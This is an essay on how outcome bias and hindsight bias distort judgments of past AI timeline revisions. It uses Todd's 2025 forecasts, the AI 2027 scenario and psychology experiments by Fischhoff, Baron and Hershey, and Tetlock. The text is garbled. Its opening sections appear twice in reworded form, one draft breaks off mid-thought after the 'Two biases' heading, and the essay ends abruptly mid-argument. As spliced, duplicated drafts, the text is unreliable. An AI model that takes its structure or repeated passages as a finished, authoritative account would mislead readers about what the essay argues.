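# Outcome bias in judging past changes of AI timelines

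## What it means to judge a change of AI timelines after the fact

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish timelines and revise them, sometimes several times a year. As AI has advanced, other people have looked back at those revisions and praised or criticized them. Outcome bias, the habit of judging a past decision by how things turned out, can distort these assessments.

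In a typical case, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing the hype from AI company CEOs. Nineteen months later, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the article and concluded that it had underestimated the pace of progress. The 2025 article's core claim was that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Of its rough predictions for the end of 2026, Todd counts about three as on track and three or four as too cautious.

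So the same argument looked gullible in 2025 and rather conservative in 2026. The critics who called it hype in 2025 may have been wrong, but the progress of 2026 cannot establish that by itself, because neither Todd nor the critics had seen it yet.

### Timelines and updates

People often quote a timeline as a single year, which leaves out, among other things, what they expect to arrive. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen events that people have in mind, from AI taking over AI research to the point at which human decisions can no longer change the course of things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones that recur in these disputes. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI for a team of the best humans. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats the best human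 experts at virtually every task. Someone can consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2035.

The other omission is the uncertainty. A timeline is a probability distribution over possible dates, including "never". In February 2026, the Metaculus forecasting community gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The median is 2033, with half the probability on either side, but it need not be the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 11% to 2029, 9% to 2030 and 7% to 2031, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the running total passes 50%.

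*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI transforms the world within about three years, and many readers took the title for a prediction of the date. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its modal year and that its medians were somewhat later. Reviewers who call a forecast wrong because its headline year has passed may be treating that year as a median when nobody offered it as one.

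An update is a change in the distribution in response to evidence or argument. The simplest kind shifts the median. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. An update can also leave the median nearly unchanged. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates, but somewhat more confidence in them because their methods were better. A decision not to update can also be right or wrong, because a forecaster who changes nothing after a surprising result is in effect judging that the result carries little information.

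### Two biases

To judge an update fairly, a reviewer has to go back to the ex ante evidence, which is what the forecaster knew, or could reasonably have found out, when making the forecast. Todd's review illustrates this, although Todd does not separate what could have been known at the time from what became clear later. Todd identifies two mistakes behind the slow forecasts of early 2025. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, nobody could yet tell whether the faster pace would last, and Todd's forecasts often assumed a pace between the old and the new. The faster pace did last. Second, Todd had been treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. On the kind of curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings.

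I would not put these in the same class, and neither should a reviewer.

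## What it means to judge a change of AI timelines after the fact

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish such forecasts and revise them, sometimes several times a year. As AI has advanced, other people have looked back and praised or criticized those revisions. Outcome bias, the habit of judging a past decision by how things turned out, can distort these assessments.

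In a typical case, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its effects, published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of uncritically accepting the hype of AI company chiefs. Nineteen months later, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the article and concluded that it had underestimated the pace of progress. Its core claim was that four drivers of progress would all continue through 2028, and so far they have. Of its rough predictions for the end of 2026, Todd counts about three as on track and three or four as too cautious.

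The same argument looked gullible in 2025 and rather conservative in 2026. The critics who called it hype in 2025 may have been wrong, but the progress of 2026 cannot establish that by itself, because neither Todd nor the critics had seen it.

### Timelines and updates

People often quote a timeline as a single year, which leaves out two things, one of them being the event they are predicting. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen events that people have in mind, from AI taking over AI research to the point at which human decisions can no longer change what happens. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones that recur in these disputes. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats the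 best human experts at virtually every task. Someone can consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2035.

The other omission is the uncertainty. A timeline is a probability distribution over possible dates, including "never". In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The year 2033 is the median, the date with half the probability on either side, but it need not be the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 11% to 2029, 9% to 2030 and 7% to 2031, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%.

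*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its modal year and that its medians were somewhat later. The title is easy to mistake for a prediction of the date, and a reviewer who calls such a forecast wrong because its headline year has passed may be treating a mode as a median.

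An update is a change in the distribution in response to evidence or argument. The simplest kind shifts the median. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. But an update can also leave the median nearly unchanged. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before, and somewhat more confidence in them, because the forecasters' methods and evidence had improved. Not updating can also be right or wrong, because a forecaster who changes nothing after a surprising result has in effect judged that the result carries little information.

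### Two biases

To judge an update fairly, a reviewer has to go back to the ex ante evidence, meaning what the forecaster knew or could reasonably have found out when making the forecast. Todd's review identifies two mistakes behind the slow forecasts of early 2025, and they look quite different by this standard. The first was about trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, Todd's forecasts often assumed a pace between the old and the new. The faster pace did last. The second mistake was about arithmetic. When progress runs steadily along a logarithmic curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. Todd had not fully taken this in, and had been treating the rise from 2% to 4% as more like one from 10% to 12%.

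Todd calls both of these mistakes. The arithmetic was wrong at the time, and a careful reader could have pointed it out. But splitting the difference between two live possibilities may have been reasonable in early 2025, and only later data made it look like an error.

Outcome bias means rating a decision or forecast as better or worse because of its result, beyond what the result reveals about the reasoning. Hindsight bias means overestimating how probable or foreseeable an outcome was beforehand, after learning that it happened. Psychologists have produced both in experiments. The two are easy to confuse, and an episode from mathematics shows the difference well.

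In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted much faster progress, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd, who recounts the exchange, had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

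Suppose two people look back on this in October 2026. The first thinks that anybody paying attention in 2025 could have predicted the result, and remembers giving it decent odds. This is hindsight bias, an error about how probable the result seemed beforehand, and the survey is strong evidence against that person's belief. The second reads the survey and accepts that the result looked remote at the time, yet still rates Schmidt as a great forecaster and thinks less of Marcus, without asking what either of them had argued. This is outcome bias, an error in grading the forecasters. Schmidt may have had excellent reasons, but one would have to read them to know. The two errors reinforce each other, since people who missed something "obvious" will seem careless.

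In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mocks people who respond to each new AI feat by saying that no one ever denied it was possible, when they had denied it themselves. This is a conversational version of the first error, though some of these people may be saving face. It is hindsight bias only if they really misremember their earlier view.

Poker players use the word "resulting" for judging a decision by its result. A player who judged every hand this way would learn to repeat bad plays that happened to win. Annie Duke, a former professional player, popularized the term in *Thinking in Bets* (2018). Her best-known example is the Seattle Seahawks' decision to pass from the one-yard line at the end of the 2015 Super Bowl. The other team intercepted the ball, and commentators called the decision one of the worst in the game's history, although interceptions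 from that position were rare and the coach had a sensible reason for the call.

### Four forecasters

Suppose four forecasters each move their median forecast for AGI from 2040 to 2032 in January 2025. Two of them live in a world where AGI arrives in 2031, and the other two live in a world where it arrives in 2045.

| | AGI arrives early, in 2031 | AGI arrives late, in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Ana compares several years of test results, looks for other explanations of the recent jump, and asks a sceptic to find holes in the case. | Boris does everything that Ana does. In 2027 a war cuts off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. |
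| Unsound reasoning | Carla watches one striking demonstration and believes an executive who is raising money. | Dev copies the date that most of his friends have settled on. |

A reviewer who looks only at arrival dates will praise Ana and Carla equally and dismiss both Boris and Dev. But Ana and Boris did the same thing, so they deserve the same mark for reasoning. Boris may not even have forecast badly. If his distribution gave a 20% chance to dates after 2044, it allowed for what happened.

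The same holds for forecasters who moved their dates later. In January 2026, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours explained why so many had done so in 2025. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, had not carried over to tasks like booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the gain from the new "reasoning" models seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and the world did not have enough chips to do that again. A forecaster who moved later for those reasons and then sees AGI arrive in 2028 is in Boris's position, with the direction reversed.

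The grounds may still not have been good enough. The price of a fixed level of performance was also falling fast. 80,000 Hours noted that OpenAI's cost of matching an earlier score on one reasoning test had dropped from $4,500 a question to $11 in about a year. Anyone who worried about running out of chips could have weighed that figure too. People can debate whether the grounds were good enough using the evidence available in 2025, without knowing when AGI will come.

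### How opinion has moved

Published timelines have changed direction twice since 2023. After the release of ChatGPT, most forecasters who revised their dates in 2023 and 2024 moved them earlier, and the first reasoning models sustained this trend into early 2025. Over the rest of 2025, most moved their dates later. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus forecast for AGI went from July 2031 at the start of that year to November 2033 about a year later. Forecasts then moved earlier again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, both moved their dates earlier by roughly a year and a half, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The same week, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast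 for superintelligence to 2030 at the latest; earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026) gives his reasons in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. But in late November the researcher Ege Erdil still had a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

### Judging before the result is in

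No one can yet give these people's forecasts a final score. As of December 2026, there is no agreement that AGI has arrived, and a probability distribution that extends past 2040 will take a long time to resolve. Judges therefore use substitutes for the final outcome.

People usually judge a change of timelines by benchmark scores, and sometimes by revenue. Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Such forecasts are valuable because they can be checked against results. But they bear on AGI only through some theory of how test scores and sales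 lead to it, and the two sides often dispute that theory. Erdil can see the same benchmark scores as Kokotajlo, yet he gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

A third substitute is other people's changes of mind. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), for example, covers experts who think superintelligence could come as soon as 2027. The people who revised their timelines in November 2026 drew on the same report, so their revisions don't each add separate evidence in favor of those who had short timelines all along. In that report, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues call the report their biggest source of evidence, Patel cites it, and Mowshowitz describes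 the whole round of revisions as a response to it.

Verdicts based on substitutes can reverse quickly. In autumn 2025 *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review posted online, found the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated". By January 2026 eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) was reporting that the scenario's lead author had rethought the date. By November the scenario's authors had returned to 2027.

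### Three questions

Much of the quarrelling comes from people answering different questions. A reviewer has to keep three of them apart.

Judging a forecast's accuracy means comparing its stated probabilities with what happened, so only the outcome counts. But a forecast can be accurate in one respect and not in another. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Somebody can be right about the direction and badly wrong about the speed and scale.

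A reviewer can start judging at once whether the reasoning behind an update was sound, by comparing the update with the evidence available at the time. Mowshowitz thinks that many people who updated in November 2026 should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the opposite complaint, that people are updating too quickly. Tadepalli argues that the METR report bears on whether AI can automate AI research but not on the further step from there to superintelligence, which people with long timelines usually doubt. Even if one of these critics turns out to have been closer on the date, that will not settle what the evidence supported in November 2026.

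Whether an action taken on a forecast was wise depends on the stakes and the alternatives as well as the probabilities. Suppose a foundation in 2023 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and pays for better security at AI laboratories. If 2028 comes without AGI, the foundation has not made a mistake, just as a homeowner whose house never burned down was not foolish to buy insurance. Mowshowitz puts the chance of superhuman AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and concludes that a plan that needs more time than that is a bad plan. A plan that stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if the crucial events come later is also bad. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about dates, but agree that either probability is high enough to require a plan that makes sense.

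## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of earlier reasoning

Psychologists have studied hindsight bias since the 1970s and outcome bias since the 1980s, often with the same method. They give several groups of people the same account of a situation, add a different ending for each group, and ask everyone to judge the situation as it was before the ending. If they assign the endings at random, a consistent difference between the groups' judgments must come from the endings.

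### Probabilities after the fact

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage, on the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, contained reasons to expect either side to win. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics.

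One group estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes without learning which had occurred. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence at the end, which presented one of the outcomes as the true one. For three of these groups the sentence was false. These are the average estimates from the English-speaking students:

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read this ending |
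|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff used four events and ran two of them twice, which gave 24 comparisons between students who read that an outcome had happened and students who did not. Reading this raised the estimated probability of the outcome in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It roughly doubled the odds students gave the outcome, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

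People can learn something from how a war ended, so a higher estimate is not in itself a mistake. The bias shows up when they try to set the ending aside. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Neither figure is clearly different from the original 10.8, so asking students to ignore the ending made little difference.

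The third experiment is the closest to reviewing old AI forecasts, where the reviewer knows the outcome and has to work out how things looked to a forecaster who didn't know it.

The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the importance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had become cautious only after sharp defeats. Among the Hebrew-speaking students, those who read no ending gave this fact 4.28, those who read of a British victory gave it 5.78, and those who read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. Students whom Fischhoff told to ignore the ending showed a similar shift, and believed they would have given the same ratings without having read the ending.

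These students had not predicted anything beforehand, but Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied people who had. In early 1972, just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people for the probabilities of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Events they had called very unlikely happened more often than their forecasts implied, but they remembered calling almost none of those events very unlikely.

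### Ratings of the decision itself

A reviewer who overestimates how foreseeable a bad result was will naturally think less of whoever failed to foresee it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told their subjects the probabilities to test whether outcomes affect ratings even without this overestimate.

In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across the seven pairs of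 cases that differed only in outcome, the average gap was 0.70 points.

This result may understate the effect, because every student rated both versions of each case and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had favoured the successes.

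People also judge a decision by how the rejected option would have turned out. In another of the experiments, a man takes a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated this choice 15.1 if he then learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won, though he had the same $200 either way. Something similar could happen to a sceptic who looks at a new AI model in 2025 and keeps a median forecast of 2045. Observers may later judge the sceptic by how an update would have turned out, without asking whether the model was good evidence for one.

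Outcomes also affected whom people were willing to trust next. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was drawing cards on behalf of both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. In one version, the classmate drew first from a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix of colours, then from an ordinary deck, and either won both times or lost both times. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less. But the classmate who lost had made the better decision, because both classmates left the mystery deck, and a black card is a reason to leave it while a red card is a reason to stay. The students had enough information to see this, but most of those who changed their minds did so in line with the outcome.

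Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 adults online. Each person read only one version, just as people judging a real decision see only one outcome. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was d = 1.1 when a physician made the decision and d = 0.77 when the patient did. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within the groups vary. These are large effects for psychology, though they come from a single story.

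The bias also appeared among people who said that outcomes should not count (d = 0.64), though only 44 people gave that answer, so the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Nearly all the students whom Baron and Hershey asked had rejected judging by results, but these adults mostly endorsed it, with an average above 4 on a five-point scale. For many people, rating decisions by their results may be a considered view as much as a mistake. Since nobody in either experiment rated the decision without being told the outcome, it is unclear how much success raises ratings and how much failure lowers them.

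### How large and how reliable

Researchers have done far more work on hindsight bias, and the results are more mixed.

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average effect of r = .17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found d = .39, with a confidence interval from .36 to .42. The two results are close, since a correlation of .17 converts to a d of about .35 when the groups are of equal size. At d = .39, an average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who do not know it, compared with 50% if knowing the outcome made no difference.

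Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. Judgments about AI timelines concern real events, so the overall average may overstate the effect on them.

Direct replications of Fischhoff's original experiments are rare. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) reran the second experiment, in which people try to disregard the outcome. With 890 participants, they found a clear effect, listed as d = 0.60 in FORRT's online catalogue of replications under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. They also recruited 608 participants to rerun a related experiment from 1977, and the catalogue lists that effect as d = 0.40 under *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

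But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowing the outcome. Pooling all their comparisons gave d = 0.12, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.37. Such an interval is normally roughly centred on the estimate, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but its main result is worded almost identically, and the two studies may share data.

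Hindsight bias is probably real but modest on average. It is unclear why it appeared so clearly in one replication and hardly at all in another. The effect also varies between people. In Fischhoff's first experiment, nearly 30% of the students who read an ending gave it no higher a probability than the average student who had not read it. A forecaster therefore cannot dismiss a critic by citing this literature. The critic may be right about what was foreseeable, and the only way to find out is to look at the evidence from the time.

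Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how people judge changes of AI timelines. Applying the results about Gurkhas and bypass operations to AI forecasts is an inference, and the real effect could be larger or smaller. The students had no stake in the answers, while people who argue about AI often have a reputation to protect. Baron and Hershey's subjects also knew the exact odds, whereas nobody knows the true odds that AGI will arrive by 2030. Someone judging an AI forecast therefore has more reason to consider the result, but can also more easily give it too much weight.

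### Why it happens

Baron and Hershey suspected that knowing an outcome draws people's attention to the arguments it supports. A death during surgery, for example, makes people think about the risk of death, which was just as good an argument against operating beforehand. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking 41 subjects how important various considerations were. Subjects gave more weight to the considerations in favour of a decision after it succeeded, but only when a physician had decided on surgery. Outcome bias still appeared without this shift when the patient had decided or the choice concerned a diagnostic test, so the shift in attention explains only part of the bias.

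Suppose a reviewer in December 2026 rereads the evidence from late 2025. The price of a fixed level of AI performance was falling fast, and training on mathematics and coding had not carried over to tasks like booking a flight. After a year of rapid progress, the falling price looks like the fact everybody should have noticed, but if progress had stalled, the same reviewer might have picked out the failure of training to carry over.

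Another explanation concerns memory. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three levels of the bias: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". At the first level, people misremember their own forecasts. When they learn a result, they connect it with what they already know, which strengthens the memories that fit and leaves the others inactive. They then partly reconstruct their old answer from this revised knowledge. A recent experiment, reported in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, supports the link with learning. In it, 300 people estimated the sugar content of foods, learned new figures, tried to recall their first estimates, and then judged other foods. The distortion in their memories correlated closely with how much they had updated their knowledge.

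People can also misremember when they changed their minds. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which participants watched or read about an unfolding event, repeatedly estimated how it would end, and later tried to reproduce their estimates. They remembered the pattern well, including how quickly their confidence had grown, but placed each rise earlier than it had happened. The events lasted less than a minute, so the result may not hold for changes that take years. If it does, someone who moved their timeline in November 2026 might sincerely remember doing so that summer, and then criticize others for being slow.

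The second level is a sense of inevitability. People look for an explanation of what happened, and the better the explanation, the more inevitable the outcome seems. Surprising results can produce more hindsight bias than expected ones if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one could have got lost. In a later version of the war experiment, the bias did not occur when the passage mentioned a chance event, probably because the event could have helped either side.

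A forecaster in 2025 could have told a plausible story that began with better reasoning models and ended in a shortage of chips. Instead, the models improved, companies bought more chips, AI began to write most of the laboratories' code, and research sped up. Told in that order, these events make the acceleration of 2026 seem inevitable.

Some of Baron and Hershey's subjects gave a simpler reason for counting outcomes. They thought of luck as a lasting trait, and one wrote that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". People might express a similar idea about an AI forecaster by saying that the forecaster has a feel for these things, though few would explicitly call it luck.

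### What helps

Opening a review with a warning about hindsight bias does not seem to protect the reviewer much from it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) concludes that telling people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might have one. Similarly, Baron and Hershey's students rejected judging by outcomes but did it anyway.

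The best-supported remedy is to consider how things could have gone otherwise. In one study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms, learned the correct diagnosis, and estimated how likely each diagnosis had seemed. Those who first had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. The equivalent for an AI forecast is to write down how AGI could have come much earlier or much later, given what people knew at the time.

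According to Roese and Vohs, thinking of two or three alternative outcomes is enough to reduce the bias. People who have to think of ten find it hard, take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched, and become more convinced that the real outcome was bound to happen. *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* also makes the general point that the bias varies with how easily the alternatives come to mind. Much of this work comes from one group of researchers, so the number is only a rough guide.

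The evidence on remedies conflicts. Roese and Vohs call considering the opposite consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report less bias than other studies. Perhaps some methods work, but the average also includes methods that don't, such as warnings. A reviewer should expect some improvement from considering the opposite and keep looking for other checks.

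Writing a forecast down is an obvious precaution against hindsight bias, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. People show less hindsight bias when they have thought their original answer through, because they remember it better, and a dated record removes the need to remember it. The record lets anyone check the claim "I said it would happen". A bare number such as "20% by 2030" does less to counter the claim "It had to happen", because it does not show why the other 80% once seemed plausible, so the record needs to include those reasons too.

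Even a perfect record of what a person knew would not remove outcome bias. Baron and Hershey gave their subjects everything the decision-maker knew, in a few lines of text, and the outcome still affected their ratings. Drawing attention to the person's thinking before asking for a verdict may help. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias by making people's intentions more prominent before others evaluated their decisions.

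Expertise may not protect against hindsight bias. The 1991 meta-analysis linked it to less bias, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Roese and Vohs think expertise helps when experts get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do. People who forecast AGI have not yet had any feedback on the main question, which is when it will arrive.

### Forecasters who judge themselves

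Forecasters also review their own records, and self-esteem can affect their judgment. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of something that went badly tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders to a disappointment tend to say they knew it all along. So after a missed forecast, the forecaster might say that nobody could have known and others might say that it was obvious, but neither remark is good evidence of what was foreseeable.

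Learning that a guess was right can make people overrate how well they reasoned. In an experiment by Bradfield and Wells, people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had had an affair. Those told they had guessed correctly were more likely to say that they had paid close attention and had good evidence, and they rated themselves as better judges of people in general. Similarly, a forecaster whose predicted date looks right as of 2026 may remember a hunch as the result of careful analysis.

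The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied for decades how experts on world politics respond when events contradict them. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (1998), he found that experts whose predictions had failed readily accepted that the predicted events almost happened, which let them claim they were almost right. This tendency was especially strong in experts with a high need for closure, a preference for definite answers over open questions. Experts tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their beliefs. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes a second defence, "off-on-timing", in which experts say the predicted event will still happen. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a third, which is to blame bad luck.

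Both sides of the argument about AI can use all of these defences. Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that AI would do most office work by the end of 2025. That person can say that the technology was nearly good enough, or that it will do the work by 2028. A sceptic who predicted that progress would stall in 2026 can say that it nearly stalled in 2025, when many forecasters moved their dates later, or that the stall is still to come.

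Such pleas are sometimes true, because some predicted events nearly happen and others happen late. Tetlock's findings give a reason to check whether the person making the plea would accept it from an opponent. An enthusiast who claims partial credit for almost being right about 2025 should be willing to give the sceptic the same credit for almost being right about the stall.

"Right but early" is a particularly weak defence of an AI timeline because the date is the main thing a timeline predicts. Someone who predicts that a government will fall can still be right about the main point if they get the year wrong. The defence is valid only if the forecaster gave later dates a reasonable probability in advance. Boris, who moved his median to 2032 and saw AGI arrive in 2045, can honestly use it if he wrote down a 20% chance of a date after 2044. If he wrote down 1%, the outcome surprised him,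 even if he remembers being less certain.

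## How much an outcome can fairly say about a forecaster

People give outcomes too much weight when they judge past reasoning, but the correct weight is usually not zero. A surgeon whose patients keep dying is probably worse than one whose patients live, even though some deaths are bad luck. It is hard to work out how much one can learn from an outcome.

### Who knew what

Baron and Hershey sort information about a decision into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knew at the time. Judge information is what only the person judging knows, which includes the outcome. Joint information is what both know.

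Suppose an employee of an AI company says in 2025 that AGI will probably arrive by 2028. The benchmark scores published that year are joint information, and the events of 2026 are judge information. If the employee had tried an unreleased model, what they saw is actor information, which a reviewer outside the company may never learn.

Baron and Hershey hold that an outcome has no direct bearing on the quality of a decision, because nobody could have used it when deciding. It does have two legitimate indirect uses, one of which is to infer what the decision maker knew. If AGI arrives in 2027, the reviewer has some reason to think the employee had seen something important. This inference matters most when the reviewer has little other evidence, or when the decision maker has a motive to mislead people about what they knew, as an executive raising money might. It matters much less for a forecaster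 who published the whole argument, because little is left to infer.

The other use of an outcome is to learn about a series of similar cases. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition learns a little about that deck and can choose better next time, but they would learn nothing from a deck they knew held 26 red and 26 black cards if they put the card back. Forecasts of benchmark scores form a series that forecasters can learn from, but AGI will arrive at most once.

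Baron and Hershey also remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. The same goes for forecasts. A reviewer who investigates only the failures will find plenty of careless reasoning but won't know how common it was in the successes.

Courts face this problem whenever a jury has to decide if an accident shows negligence. In *Hindsight Evidence*, the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin proposes that an outcome counts as evidence to the extent that it was more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities a Bayes factor. Suppose a reviewer thinks a forecaster is equally likely to have reasoned carefully or copied a friend. If careful people come within five years of the right date 45% of the time and copiers do so 30% of the time, a forecast that comes this close has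 a Bayes factor of 1.5. That raises the probability that the forecaster was careful from 50% to 60%, which helps the reviewer but doesn't settle the question.

It also can't separate Ana from Carla, who moved to the same date for very different reasons.

### The case for hindsight

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias, the tendency to think that someone's evidence supported a hypothesis more strongly once one knows the hypothesis is true, is rational. For example, a juror who reads about a dangerous stretch of railway will judge that a derailment was more probable if they know that one happened. Hedden thinks this knowledge often should raise the juror's estimate, for two independent reasons.

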